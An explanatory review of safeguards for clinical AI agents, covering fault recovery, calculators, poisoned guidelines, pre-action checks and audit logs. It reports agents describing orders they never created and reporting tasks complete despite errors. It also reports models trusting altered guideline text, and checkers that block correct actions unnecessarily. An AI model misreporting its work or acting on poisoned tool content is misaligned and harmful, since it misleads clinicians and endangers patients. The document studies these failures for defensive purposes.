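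The researchers tested eight small open models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, making nine configurations. To separate recovery from general ability, they looked at the tasks each configuration had completed when the tools worked. On those tasks, agents without MedGuard failed 32.2% to 67.8% of the tests with faults.

MedGuard raised safe success on these tasks by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. This gain is the average of a difference calculated separately for each task:

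gain = (1/|*C*|) Σₜ (1/|*H*ₜ|) Σₕ (*Y*ₜₕ with MedGuard − *Y*ₜₕ without)

*C* is the set of tasks the model completed without faults, *Hₜ* is the set of faults applied to task *t*, and *Y* is safe success. If a task has five faults and the agent recovers from two without MedGuard and four with it, the task contributes 0.4. Every task counts equally, however many faults it has.

The table gives the gain beside the success rates on all tasks, including those a model could not complete even with working tools.

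| Model | Success without faults | Success with faults | Success with faults and MedGuard | Gain on tasks completed without faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, extended reasoning | 87.8% | 44.8% | 88.6% | 46.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, no extended reasoning | 52.9% | 22.8% | 43.4% | 44.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.1% | 29.5% | 52.6% | 41.7 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 23.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 32.5 points |
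| Ministral-3-8B | 70.2% | 47.5% | 75.6% | 21.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 51.2% | 75.9% | 20.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 20.2 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.2% | 37.5% | 46.0% | 15.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.0% | 25.3% | 32.6% | 13.7 points |

Llama gained 20.2 points on the 34 tasks it could do, but it still failed more than 86% of all tests with faults. Qwen2.5-14B's improvement across all tasks was small enough that it could be due to chance. Every model tested is far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which might recover from more faults unaided. The researchers chose how often each fault occurred, so these rates do not predict how often an agent would fail in a hospital.

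### Checking by instruction or by software

A hospital could tell the agent to check its results. Zhan and colleagues tested this by giving agents a checklist covering patient identity, evidence and the outcome of writes, along with the same tools MedGuard used. In another version, software showed the agent the authoritative records but let the model draw the conclusions.

| Model | No safeguard | Checklist | Records shown to agent | MedGuard |
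|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8% | 51.2% | 56.7% | 71.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.0% | 59.9% | 57.6% | 79.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.0% | 69.4% | 71.0% | 92.2% |

The figures are rates of safe success with faults. The checklist clearly helped only Ministral, and showing the records helped little more. These three models benefited mostly from having software carry out the checks and choose the recovery step. Llama, the fourth model in this experiment, did not do clearly better with MedGuard than with the checklist.

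Removing MedGuard's checks on retrieved results lowered success by 6.5 to 15.6 points in the same three models. Removing its comparison of records before and after a write lowered success by 4.8 to 7.4 points. Removing the general retries and interface repair made no clear difference.

The extra checks required more tool calls, but agents read and wrote 18% to 37% less text, counting the history they reread at each step. When all agents were limited to 12 calls, including MedGuard's own, the three models still gained 14.5 to 21.0 points over no safeguard, so MedGuard's advantage did not come only from having more calls.

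The evidence for software over instructions was weaker on a separate set of 100 questions, which covered 45 patients and required no changes to the record. Across 500 tests with faults, GPT-OSS answered 133 correctly without a safeguard, 175 with the checklist and 187 with MedGuard, but the difference between the checklist and MedGuard could be due to chance. For Ministral and Llama, MedGuard made no clear difference even compared with no safeguard.

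### When an order may or may not have been saved

The duplicate potassium order happened because a confirmation never reached the agent. The agent cannot distinguish a saved order whose confirmation was lost from an order that the system never saved. Never resending unconfirmed orders would avoid duplicates but leave some patients without treatment.

MedToolFault included 60 tests of each situation, with the same "outcome unknown" response in both. When the first write had been saved, Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning produced 51 duplicates under a policy of retrying after every timeout, and five when the model chose whether to retry. With MedGuard, none of the nine configurations created a duplicate in these tests.

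MedGuard searches the patient's record for equivalent entries before it sends a write. If the response is ambiguous, it searches again and compares the identifiers of the entries it finds. The rule is then:

| Second search | What MedGuard concludes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| One new equivalent entry | The first attempt was saved | Accepts it without resending |
| No new equivalent entry | The first attempt was not saved | Resends once |
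| Several new entries, or the search fails | The outcome is unknown | Leaves it unconfirmed |

The first search matters because the record may already contain a similar order. Suppose a physician ordered the same potassium dose yesterday. If the agent searched only after a timeout, it would find yesterday's order and could mistake it for today's. If it also searched before submitting the order, it can check whether the number of matching orders rose from one to two, which means the new order was saved, or stayed at one, which means it wasn't.

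Having no duplicates does not show that the right order exists. Llama and Phi-4-mini produced no duplicates in these tests, even without MedGuard, but both completed few tasks correctly.

### Where MedGuard failed

The rule assumes that a saved entry becomes visible immediately and that nobody else is writing similar ones. Zhan and colleagues broke each assumption in turn. When they temporarily hid a saved write from the second search, all four models they tested failed in all 60 attempts. Under the rule, MedGuard would find no new entry in that situation and resend, creating the duplicate that the rule is meant to prevent. A hospital whose order system updates slowly would need to wait and search again, or ask a clinician, before resending.

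In the other test, a second writer added an equivalent entry at about the same time, as could happen when a night physician and the agent both respond to the same low potassium. GPT-OSS succeeded in 60 of 120 attempts, up from 3 without MedGuard. Counting new entries does not show who wrote them. A more reliable design would attach a unique identifier to each request so that the order system could recognise a repeat. Zhan and colleagues leave better attribution of writes to future work.

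Forbidden changes became more common for several models and less common for others. Each configuration had 202 tests that included a fault and required a change to the record. Among these, the number with a forbidden change rose from 125 to 174 for Llama and from 22 to 71 for Phi-4-mini. It also rose for Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning. It fell from 67 to 5 for Gemma, from 73 to 48 for Ministral and from 36 to 13 for Qwen3.5.

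One possible explanation for the increases is that a fault sometimes stops a weak agent before it writes to the record. Once MedGuard clears the fault, the agent has better access to results but still makes poor decisions about what to do with them, so it goes on to write something wrong.

The overall success rate can rise even when forbidden changes become more common. In an additional set of tasks with different decision rules, MedGuard raised Ministral's safe success by 22.9 points. But among the 504 tests that required a change to the record, the number with a forbidden change rose from 172 to 307. The improvement came from tasks that called for leaving the record unchanged.

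MedGuard's error messages caused a different problem. In tasks that required actions based on outside data, it replaced detailed messages about invalid search terms with a general notice that verification had failed. Qwen3.5 then repeated its invalid requests and never made the required changes. Its successes fell from 481 to 297 of 732 in tests with faults, and from 125 to 69 of 138 with working tools. Forbidden changes fell from 12 to zero over the same tests, so a hospital that counted only those would have seen an improvement. GPT-OSS's successes on the same tasks rose from 519 to 726. Passing on the original error message might fix Qwen3.5's problem, but the researchers did not test this.

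The test for temporary failures was also easier than it appears. MedGuard often makes its own preliminary call, which could use up the single injected error before the agent encountered it. When the researchers injected the error into the operation the agent was attempting, MedGuard lowered GPT-OSS's success by 2.8 points.

All of these experiments ran in simulation, where MedGuard could always consult an authoritative record. In a hospital, the laboratory system and the patient's chart may disagree, with no automatic way to decide between them. Zhan and colleagues conclude that their results do not justify letting MedGuard authorise clinical actions without human oversight.

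### Using a calculator for the arithmetic

Some results come from a calculation, which brings further ways to fail. The potassium protocol depends on kidney function, which the Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. For a man, it is

creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

with weight in kilograms and creatinine in mg/dL. If the 71-year-old is a man who weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine of 2.0, his clearance is about 34 mL/min. If the agent uses a creatinine of 1.1 from an earlier admission, it gets 61 mL/min and may choose the protocol branch for healthier kidneys. The arithmetic is correct both times.

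*MedCalc-Bench*, a test of medical calculations, separates errors in knowing the formula, extracting the inputs and doing the arithmetic. A validated calculator can remove formula and arithmetic errors, but it will still return a result from an outdated creatinine value. The checks on patient, unit and date therefore have to cover the calculator's inputs.

*Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* describes a 2025 study by Goodell and colleagues in which purpose-built calculators reduced incorrect answers from 64% to 4.8% for agents using GPT models and from 88% to 16% for agents using LLaMA models. The calculators worked better than letting the model look up information or write its own code.

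A newer system writes the calculators as well. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 turn published rules into code for 55 calculators. A much smaller model then extracted the inputs from each patient's note, and the code did the calculation. The system answered 86.7% of 1,100 test cases correctly, 24 percentage points more than the best result from prompting a model with one worked example.

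Extraction errors could account for most of the remaining failures. The small model extracted 97.5% of individual inputs correctly, and the 55 calculators need 328 inputs in total, or about six each. If errors were independent, all six inputs would be right about 86% of the time (0.975⁶), close to the system's overall accuracy. Zhong and colleagues also trace the remaining failures mainly to extraction errors and the benchmark's rules about answer format.

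Code that always gives the same output for the same input can still be wrong. Zhong and colleagues tested each generated calculator on eight randomly chosen examples and acknowledge that these may not cover every branch. If one branch applies to 10% of patients, eight random examples would miss it about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). A hospital should test every branch and the values on either side of each cut-off, such as a creatinine clearance just above and just below the limit for a reduced potassium dose.

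High scores on such tests are weak evidence that an agent would choose the right calculator. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) argues that the benchmark mainly tests formula recall and decimal arithmetic, and recommends testing input extraction and the choice of calculator instead. Choosing a calculator is hard for both models and people. In *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, Wan, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to recommend calculators for clinical situations. On a subset of 100 questions, the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 66.0%, while two human annotators averaged 79.5%.

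Newer benchmarks combine these difficulties. *MedCalc-Pro* (2026) includes cases that do not name the calculator, require several, or use one calculator's output as another's input. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) gave 23 models loosely worded tasks and a patient database to search. Claude Opus 4.5 reached a calculation accuracy of 33.9%, and some models tended to avoid the tools. Later models may score higher, but supplying a calculator does not ensure that an agent will use it. The hospital could spare the potassium agent this decision by having its software calculate kidney function before the agent opens the protocol.

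### Altered guidelines

An agent may use the right patient's current potassium result and calculate correctly, but still follow a protocol that someone has altered. Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, tested whether models could tell authentic guidelines from altered ones. They wrote 500 hospital cases and, for each, paired an authentic guideline excerpt with a version containing one harmful or misleading change. Each of 21 models read the case and both excerpts, then had to choose the more trustworthy excerpt.

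The models chose the altered version 40.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Position affected their choices more than content did. They chose the authentic excerpt 82.3% of the time when it came first, but only 36.7% when it came second. In about two-thirds of the wrong choices, the model's explanation treated the two texts as equivalent.

The paper reports that models did worst when the change removed or altered safety information, such as a warning or a dose. That ranking is less certain than the overall result, because the failures listed by type of change add up to 5,616, but the models made only 4,266 wrong choices in total. The task was also artificial, since the models could not search for other sources or decline to choose. The effect of position is still a concern in hospitals, where search software determines which document an agent sees first.

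Software can detect changes to a protocol without interpreting the text. When the hospital approves its potassium protocol, it can store a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text that will almost certainly change if anyone edits even one character. Before the agent uses the protocol, software recalculates the fingerprint and compares it with the stored one. The agent can then open only approved documents, and clinicians remain responsible for whether those documents are correct, current and suitable for the patient.

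This method does not work for documents the hospital has never approved, such as a letter from another hospital that gives the wrong side for a patient's collapsed lung. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) included such a letter in a simulation. Even with fixed rules and a second model checking the agents' work, 17.4% of the tests with misleading information ended in a high-severity error.

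## Checking actions before they reach the patient record

A clinical agent can retrieve the right documents and still write something false. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, the misleading letter about a collapsed lung and the department's correct report both concern the right patient and come from known sources, so a check on what tools return could pass both. The agent still has to choose which to rely on. It can also overstate a report by recording a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) as confirmed when the report says only that one cannot be ruled out, or copy a finding from yesterday's X-ray into its summary of today's scan.

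A pre-action check examines a change after the agent proposes it and before software carries it out. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from checking a whole plan before the first step and from reviewing a run after it ends. A check of the whole plan could show that it includes a potassium order but no repeat test, but an agent that chooses each step after seeing the previous result has no complete plan to check. A review after the run cannot prevent harm the agent has already done.

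### From proposal to execution

Suppose the potassium agent wants to file a draft order. The checks could run as follows:

1. The agent fills in a structured request that names the patient, drug, dose, reason and supporting laboratory result. Software can check separate fields more easily than a paragraph of text.
2. A permission check establishes whether the agent may draft orders for this patient.
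3. Deterministic rules, which are fixed code, compare the request with the record. One rule might reject a dose above the protocol's limit for poor kidney function.
4. A second language model reads the request alongside the source documents. It looks for problems that the rules cannot express, such as a nurse's note that contradicts the stated reason for the order.
5. If every check passes, the software files the draft. If one fails, the software returns the reason to the agent, which may revise the request a limited number of times. If the agent cannot resolve the problem, it asks a clinician to decide.

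The designer must also decide what happens if the second model crashes or returns an unreadable answer. Blocking the action prevents an unchecked change but may delay care.

### The Charité simulation

Researchers at Charité, a university hospital in Berlin, tested such a sequence in October 2026. They prepared 48 synthetic cases, 16 for each of three tasks. In the first task, the agent recorded a finding and whether anyone had told the referring physician about it. In the second, it drafted the radiology section for a tumour board, a meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment. In the third, it updated the status of a recommended follow-up scan.

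For 43 of the cases, the researchers wrote a second version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement. None of these statements gave the agent instructions, so the study did not test deliberate attacks. Each of the six agents ran all 91 variants in three configurations, for a total of 1,638 runs.

- With permissions only, standard system checks confirmed such things as whether the patient existed and whether the agent had access.
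- The next configuration added 11 deterministic rules. They required a source for every clinical statement and checked that the source existed, was current and belonged to the right examination. They also checked that the record contained any event the agent claimed, such as a telephone call to a physician.
- The last configuration added a model checker, Google's Gemma-4-31B, which reviewed every action that passed the rules. It could read all the documents available to the agent and looked for overstated certainty, wrong time references, contradictions and omissions.

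The agent could revise each blocked action up to twice. A separate program then compared every saved statement with a reference that three radiologists had agreed on. An error was high-severity if it could have immediate consequences for the patient, such as recording a finding that needs treatment on the wrong side of the body. The table gives the share of runs with at least one such error, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

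| | Permissions only | Rules | Rules and model checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity error, all cases | 19.4% (12.7–26.2) | 16.7% (11.0–22.3) | 13.2% (8.0–18.4) |
| Without misleading information | 14.9% | 11.5% | 8.3% |
| With misleading information | 25.0% | 21.6% | 17.4% |
| Task completed correctly | 60.1% | 63.4% | 64.9% |

Every case ran under all three configurations, so differences within cases are more informative than the overlap between the intervals. Rules alone changed the error rate by −2.8 percentage points, but the interval (−6.1 to +0.5) includes zero, so the rules may have had no effect. A different statistical model of the same data did show a reduction (odds ratio 0.79, interval 0.65 to 0.96), so the evidence for the rules is borderline. Adding the model checker changed the rate by a further −3.5 points (−6.3 to −0.7). Together, the two layers changed it by −6.2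 points (−9.5 to −3.0), removing about a third of the errors.

These averages across the six agents were exploratory. The researchers had planned to analyse each agent separately, and every agent's interval included zero. The choice of agent mattered more than the safeguards. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a high-severity error in 7.3% of runs with permissions only, while the other five agents did so in 11.5% to 17.7% of runs even with both layers. A related Claude model had helped draft the cases, which may have given Claude Sonnet 5.5 an advantage.

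### Why a citation does not make a statement true

The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of runs with misleading information, whether or not a high-severity error followed (135 of 162 runs with an error, 507 of 612 without). The errors therefore seem to come mostly from misjudging the document, not from missing it. MiniMax M3 was an exception and often made errors without opening the document.

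Agents wrote 268 statements with high-severity errors in these runs, and 156 of them (58%) cited the altered document as their source. Requiring a citation makes it possible to check that a letter exists and that the agent cited the current version, but not whether the letter is right about which lung collapsed.

One case shows what such rules can do. A patient's planned CT scan of the aorta unexpectedly showed a pulmonary embolism that was straining the heart. Nobody had documented telling the referring physician. A chest X-ray report from the day before described fluid around the lung and noted that someone had reported that finding by telephone.

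GLM-5.3, an open model, used nine calls to read the records and tried to save a summary of the CT scan on the tenth. The summary correctly recorded the embolism as not communicated, but it also listed the fluid from the X-ray as "communicated in person". A physician reading this could have assumed that someone had already passed on the CT results. A rule blocked the summary because the X-ray report belonged to another examination. The agent removed the statement about the fluid, asked for someone to tell the referring physician about the embolism, and reported the task complete.

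The rule compared two examination numbers and did not have to interpret either report. When the same agent ran with permissions only, it omitted the request to contact the physician, which was also a high-severity error. A single run of each configuration cannot show whether the block prompted the agent to make the request.

In another episode, the rule caught a real fault but did not prevent the error. Image-analysis software had flagged a possible embolism, and the department's CT report was still a draft. An outside scan from two days earlier had shown no embolism. The agent recorded the embolism as "definitely absent", cited the outside scan and labelled its statement a final report. A rule rejected the label because no one had released a final report. The agent removed the label and resubmitted the rest, and the false statement entered the record even though the model checker was also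 running.

With both layers in use, 170 runs had at least one block that stopped a real violation, but 41 of those (24%) still ended with a high-severity error. Across all configurations, 55% of high-severity violations occurred in the agent's report that the task was complete, for example when it had not asked anyone to resolve a conflict between documents. The researchers recommend flagging statements that conflict with another source, requiring the agent to state its uncertainty when sources disagree, and having a person confirm the work before the agent closes a task.

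### The cost of unnecessary blocks

Most blocks stopped actions that would have caused no violation. This was true of 125 of 196 blocks (64%) with rules alone and 404 of 595 (68%) with both layers, so block precision, the share of blocks that stop a real violation, was 36% and 32% respectively. With rules alone, about half of the unnecessary blocks came from a single rule, which rejected any claim about status that the researchers had not written a check for.

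Block precision leaves out the wrong actions that a check lets through. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which sets out a general framework for pre-action checks, uses two other measures:

applicability = correct actions allowed / all proposed actions

safety = 1 − (wrong actions allowed / all actions allowed)

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 100 of them wrong, and a check blocks 40 of the wrong actions and 45 of the correct ones. Applicability is 855/1,000, or 85.5%, and safety is 1 − 60/915, or 93.4%. Without the check, both would be 90%. Block precision is 40/85, or 47%.

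A check's precision falls as the agent improves, even if the check itself doesn't change. If only 20 of the 1,000 actions were wrong and the check blocked the same shares of wrong and correct actions, it would stop 8 wrong ones and 49 correct ones, for a precision of 14%. This may partly explain why the rules in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* had a precision of 11% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but 73% for Gemma-4-31B, although those figures come from only 35 and 15 blocks, respectively.

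In the simulation, blocked actions went back to the agent, so unnecessary blocks added fairly little work. Agents used an average of 0.3 to 3.2 more tool calls per run with both layers than with permissions only, and they completed no fewer tasks overall. Unnecessary blocks could still disrupt individual runs. In the collapsed-lung case, the checks blocked MiniMax M3's summary four times without good reason, and the agent finished without saving it.

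Sending every block to a clinician would take far more time. About 32 of every 100 blocks would stop a violation. At five minutes each, reviewing 100 blocks would take 8 hours and 20 minutes, including 5 hours and 40 minutes on the 68 actions that were already acceptable. The simulation produced 100 blocks for about every 92 runs, so a ward with 40 runs a day could expect about 44 blocks a day, 30 of them unnecessary. The real number might be lower because some blocks repeated an earlier objection to the same action, which a clinician could settle the first time. But clinicians who find nothing wrong two times out of three may stop reading the alerts carefully.

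A hospital could let the agent revise first and involve a clinician only if the revision also fails. That would reduce clinicians' workload, but it would not have caught the false "definitely absent" entry, because the revised version passed. *Look Before You Leap* treats unnecessary refusals as recoverable, since the agent can try again. In a hospital, this is true only if the patient can wait. An urgent potassium order would need to go straight to a clinician after the first block.

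### What rules and model checkers can each detect

| | Deterministic rules | Model checker |
|---|---|---|
| What it can check | Identifiers, document versions, dose limits, recorded events | Certainty, negation, contradictions and omissions in free text |
| Consistency | The same input always gives the same decision | Decisions can vary between runs |
| Typical miss | A false statement that satisfies every rule | A false statement that looks well supported |
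| Speed | Usually a quick lookup | At least one more model call per action |
| Upkeep | Staff revise rules when protocols or record formats change | Staff retest the checker when its model or prompt changes |

In one case involving a growing lung nodule, Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to record the follow-up as complete, although the latest CT report recommended a biopsy. A rule detected that the agent had cited a report from the wrong examination, and the model checker detected that a passage it had quoted did not exist. The agent then quoted the latest report accurately but kept the status as complete, and the model checker blocked it again because the recommended biopsy contradicted that status. Simple code could also have caught the invented quotation by searching for it in the report, but recognising the contradiction required understanding what the report meant.

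In the Charité simulation, the checker read the same misleading documents as the agents and removed only about a fifth of the high-severity errors that remained after the rules. To test a stronger checker, the researchers replaced Gemma-4-31B with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents. The error rate rose by 2.1 percentage points (−4.3 to +8.4), and only 28% of the blocks with this checker in place were justified. With one run for each agent, a modest benefit remains possible, but the result gives no reason to expect a larger model to fix the problem.

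A model checker can also be too strict or too slow. Before the main study, Gemma-4-31B blocked three or four of 20 correct sequences of actions, depending on the run. Another candidate, gpt-oss-120b, blocked 12 of 20 and took about 25 minutes per run. Those tests used earlier versions of the checker's instructions, so the comparison is approximate. The main study's reported processing times exclude the checker, so the delay it adds is unknown.

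A checker may also react to the topic of a text instead of its content, for example by blocking anything that mentions opioids. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026) describes a test for this that uses 4,875 pairs of texts. The texts in each pair share a topic and have similar lengths, but one breaks a policy and the other complies, so a checker that relies on topic alone will do no better than chance.

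### Rules in a simulated health record

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for deterministic rules. The researchers studied three benchmarks with explicit requirements, including MedAgentBench, and found that fixed code could enforce 74% of the requirements. Of those enforceable requirements, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly of the details in a tool call. When the requirements appeared only in the agent's instructions, agents violated enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. On a customer service benchmark, moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 reduced the share of runs with violations from 52% to 20%.

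The violations disappeared by design, because the code refuses every prohibited call. Agents still completed at least as many tasks as before, which is the more useful finding. Hong and colleagues suggest that a clear refusal helps the agent find a permitted alternative.

This is consistent with the small effect of rules at Charité, because the studies counted different things. Hong and colleagues counted violations of the rules their code enforced. The Charité researchers counted statements that were clinically wrong, including those that broke none of the 11 rules. A hospital that measured only compliance with its rules could report no violations even if an agent recorded a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

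Someone also has to write the rules. According to *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), MedAgentBench has no safety policy of its own, so Hong and colleagues created one with 88 rules and hand-coded checks for 23 of them. The paper describes software that automatically translated the same policy into executable checks and covered more of the rules. Its evaluation replayed recorded runs to measure coverage and did not test whether agents could still complete their work. Automatic translation reduces the coding, but clinicians would still need to review the result, because the software would enforce a dose limit even if it had been mistranslated.

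Designers can also combine the two methods within a single decision. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) uses a language model to extract the facts and fixed code to follow whole clinical guidelines, much as Zhong and colleagues did for calculators. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes a system for checking clinical trial reports in which a model may only suggest items for review, and fixed code or a person decides whether the report contains an error. A hospital could treat a model checker's objections the same way, but it would need enough staff to review them.

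### Screening answers to patients

Checks can also cover text that goes directly to a patient, who may act on it before any clinician sees it. *CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers patients' medical questions. A small model classifies the question, asks about missing facts such as pregnancy, and passes safety instructions to GPT-4o-mini, which writes the answer. Two model evaluators then score the answer from 1 to 5, one for clinical risk and the other for false or unsupported claims. The system releases the answer only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise it revises the answer up to three times and sends a refusal if no revision passes.

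On 466 deliberately difficult questions, the safety instructions reduced the share of answers with a safety violation from 19.7% to 2.8%. For prescription requests, the share fell from 57.7% to 11.3%. This improvement came from guiding the model before it wrote rather than checking its answers afterward. Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that the system may be too cautious and refer low-risk questions to clinicians unnecessarily.

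The evidence for the later checks is weaker. Evaluators rated 98.7% to 99.8% of the full system's answers acceptable across three sets of questions, but these same evaluators decide which answers to release. In a separate test on 200 medical questions, the evaluator for unsupported claims distinguished true answers from false ones with an AUROC of only 0.77, and it was less sensitive to errors that sounded plausible. Nasarian and colleagues leave clinician labelling to future work, so the rate of unsafe answers that pass both evaluators remains uncertain.

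The whole process took an average of 13.8 seconds per question, including writing the answer. A patient might accept that delay in a chat, but an agent making ten changes to a record at the same pace would take more than two minutes.

### Building clinical rules into the agent's software

Zheng, Chua and colleagues propose software that would turn every agent action into a plan with built-in checks (*From Guardrails to Compilers*). They do not claim to have implemented it, so its effect on errors and its running cost are unknown.

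The main example is a patient with advanced bowel cancer and a KRAS mutation, which makes the drug cetuximab unsuitable. If the agent suggested cetuximab, a rule would detect the prohibited combination of mutation and drug class, withhold the recommendation and log a warning. Another rule would check orders for drugs cleared by the kidneys against the patient's most recent kidney test result.

The design distinguishes strict prohibitions from guidelines that a clinician may have good reason to depart from. The software could refuse an action, allow it with a logged warning or prompt a clinician to confirm it. For a patient who has run out of standard treatments, an oncologist could choose a drug outside the guideline by recording a reason and signing it. Checks for dangerous drugs would always run, while the software could prioritize less important checks by their value and the resources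 they use.

Guidelines take a lot of work to turn into rules because they contain exceptions and ambiguous passages, and some change several times a year. Zheng and colleagues propose encoding only the parts that code can decide and leaving the rest to clinicians. Hospitals would share packages of rules, each tied to one version of a guideline. Before using a package, a hospital could run it on past patients and count how often it blocked appropriate treatment or allowed prohibited treatment. Zheng and colleagues suggest first testing the whole design by applying one class of rules to real work in a tumour board or intensive care unit, then measuring what the checks catch and how much burden they add.

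## What an audit log must record

Some errors get past pre-action checks, as they did in the Charité simulation. If such an error harms a patient, investigators need to establish what information the agent had, what it did, which version was running, who was told and who made the decision. The patient's chart seldom shows this, because it records the finished order or note and omits most of the steps that led to it.

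### From questions to fields

| Question after harm | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| What did the agent know? | Patient and task identifiers, and each tool call with its time, arguments, full result and source |
| What did it do? | Every attempted change, the receiving system's reply, and a request number that stays the same when the agent retries |
| Which version acted? | Versions of the model, prompt, tools, protocol and risk score |
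| Who was told? | The recipient of each message, when it went out and when someone opened it |
| Who decided? | The risk score and threshold, the checks that ran and their results, and the clinician's response with its reason |

*ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed governance framework for clinical agents, has a similar list. Its decision record covers the context the agent received, the agent's proposal, the critique of that proposal and the action that followed. It also includes an identifier that links the whole episode, the version of the care pathway, the policies applied, the risk tier and the sign-offs required. For each piece of evidence, the record gives its strength, its contraindications and whether it applies to the patient.

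Two of *ClinGuard*'s fields hold pointers to the patient's data and a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the context. Investigators can follow the pointers to a laboratory result and use the hash to check that the data they retrieve match what the agent received. But if the laboratory has since corrected the result and the record system kept no old version, the hash will show a mismatch, and investigators won't be able to recover the original value from it. To preserve that value, the hospital must either keep old versions or copy the value into the log.

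In *From Guardrails to Compilers*, Zheng and colleagues also require that when an agent condenses several records into one claim, an auditor can trace that claim to each original record. They require a signed reason when a clinician departs from a guideline. The log should include that reason so that nobody can later pass off a failure as a deliberate choice.

The software around the model should write the log, because the agent's own account can be wrong. In PhysicianBench, agents described orders they had never created. A log copied from their notes would contain the same errors, but a log of the actual tool calls and replies would show that no order reached the record.

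### Four entries from the potassium case

Suppose the potassium agent starts work shortly after 1 p.m. and retrieves the 6 a.m. result of 2.9 mmol/L, although the laboratory released the noon result of 4.1 at 12:40 p.m. The agent drafts an order that the patient no longer needs after the morning's potassium drip, and a physician signs it. The log might contain these entries, all with the same patient, task and version identifiers:

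| Entry | Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13:05:02 | Laboratory query | Requested latest potassium. Received 2.9 mmol/L, final, sampled at 06:00. Source: copy of laboratory data last updated at 11:30 |
| 2 | 13:05:09 | Protocol lookup | Potassium protocol, version 7, branch for poor kidney function. Input: 2.9 from entry 1 |
| 3 | 13:05:21 | Draft order | 20 mmol potassium chloride by mouth. Passed: patient match, result less than 8 hours old. Risk score 0.162, threshold 0.20 |
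| 4 | 13:18:40 | Physician's response | Signed 6 seconds after opening the draft. Screen showed potassium 2.9 without a sample time. No reason entered |

Entry 1 shows that the agent used a seven-hour-old sample from a copy of the data that was older than the noon result. To learn that a newer result existed, an investigator would have to compare the log with the laboratory system, which would show the 4.1 and its release time.

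The other entries suggest why nobody caught the error. The only check on the result's age accepted results up to eight hours old, and no rule checked whether the patient had received potassium since the sample was taken. The physician's screen did not show the sample time. Six seconds is too short for a careful review, but the log cannot show what the physician already knew about the patient or whether they had looked at the results on another screen.

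*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter in a governance handbook for academic medical centres, recommends logging agents' actions in as much detail as human actions, including the agent, patient, resource, time and resulting action. However, its table of controls allows summary-level logging when an agent only reads records. A summary might state that the agent read laboratory results at 13:05. If a result had recently been updated, an investigator could not tell whether the agent received the old value or received the new one and ignored it. Receiving the old value would point to a problem with the copied data, while ignoring the new one would point to a problem with the model or its instructions. Logs therefore need to record read requests in as much detail as changes to the record.

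### Using existing health-data standards

Hospitals already have formats for some of this information in FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data published by HL7. *Resource AuditEvent* defines a record of who did what, when, where and why, and *Resource Provenance* defines a record of how a piece of health data came to exist. The agent's laboratory query would produce an AuditEvent, and its draft order could have both types of record.

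The details below come from the second full ballot of FHIR's sixth release, a draft that HL7's members vote on. The current published version is 5.0.0.

| Information | Where FHIR can hold it | Limitation for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, hospital stay and time | Separate AuditEvent fields, including when the event occurred and when software recorded it | Only the recording time is mandatory |
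| Query and result | Query parameters and a reference to the data used | The reference should identify a version, but the server may not keep old versions |
| Agent and responsible person | Provenance fields for the actor and for whoever delegated the task | The field for the delegator does not accept software |
| Risk score, threshold and checks | Name-and-value pairs attached to the data used, or a custom extension | Hospitals may use different names for the same thing |
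| Reason for the action | A free-text "why" field in Provenance | The field is new in the draft release |
| Protection against later changes | A digital signature in Provenance | Neither record type has its own field for the previous entry's hash |

A FHIR Provenance record could name the potassium agent as the actor and the physician as the person it acted for. If a lead agent delegated a task to a specialist agent, however, the record could not name the lead agent in the field used for the physician, although an older FHIR release accepted a device there. A hospital with several cooperating agents would need another way to record who assigned each task.

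The "basedOn" field in AuditEvent can also link an action to the proposal behind it. For example, the record of a signed potassium order could link to the agent's draft, so an auditor could find drafts that no one had acted on.

HL7 is developing a separate guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, that requires a label on every piece of data that AI has produced or changed. The label shows only that AI was involved, not how much it contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result. An optional Provenance record can add the model's name and version, the prompts, the patient data supplied and the human reviewers. A hospital could therefore follow the guide by labelling the potassium order but keep none of the details needed to investigate it.

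The system that produces a record must label any AI involvement, because HL7 excludes detecting it from the guide's scope. If a faulty agent writes an order without the label, the guide provides no method for finding that order.

HL7's guide also leaves gaps in what to record about agents. It includes an extension for the certainty of an AI inference, which could hold a confidence score, but it leaves out chains of AI models and the automated checks on their output. An earlier draft mentioned tool calls and work shared among agents, but described these workflows as "complex to capture" and suggested attaching a process diagram. The current guide's list of factors to record does not name tool calls. The guide is still a working build that HL7 has not authorised for publication.

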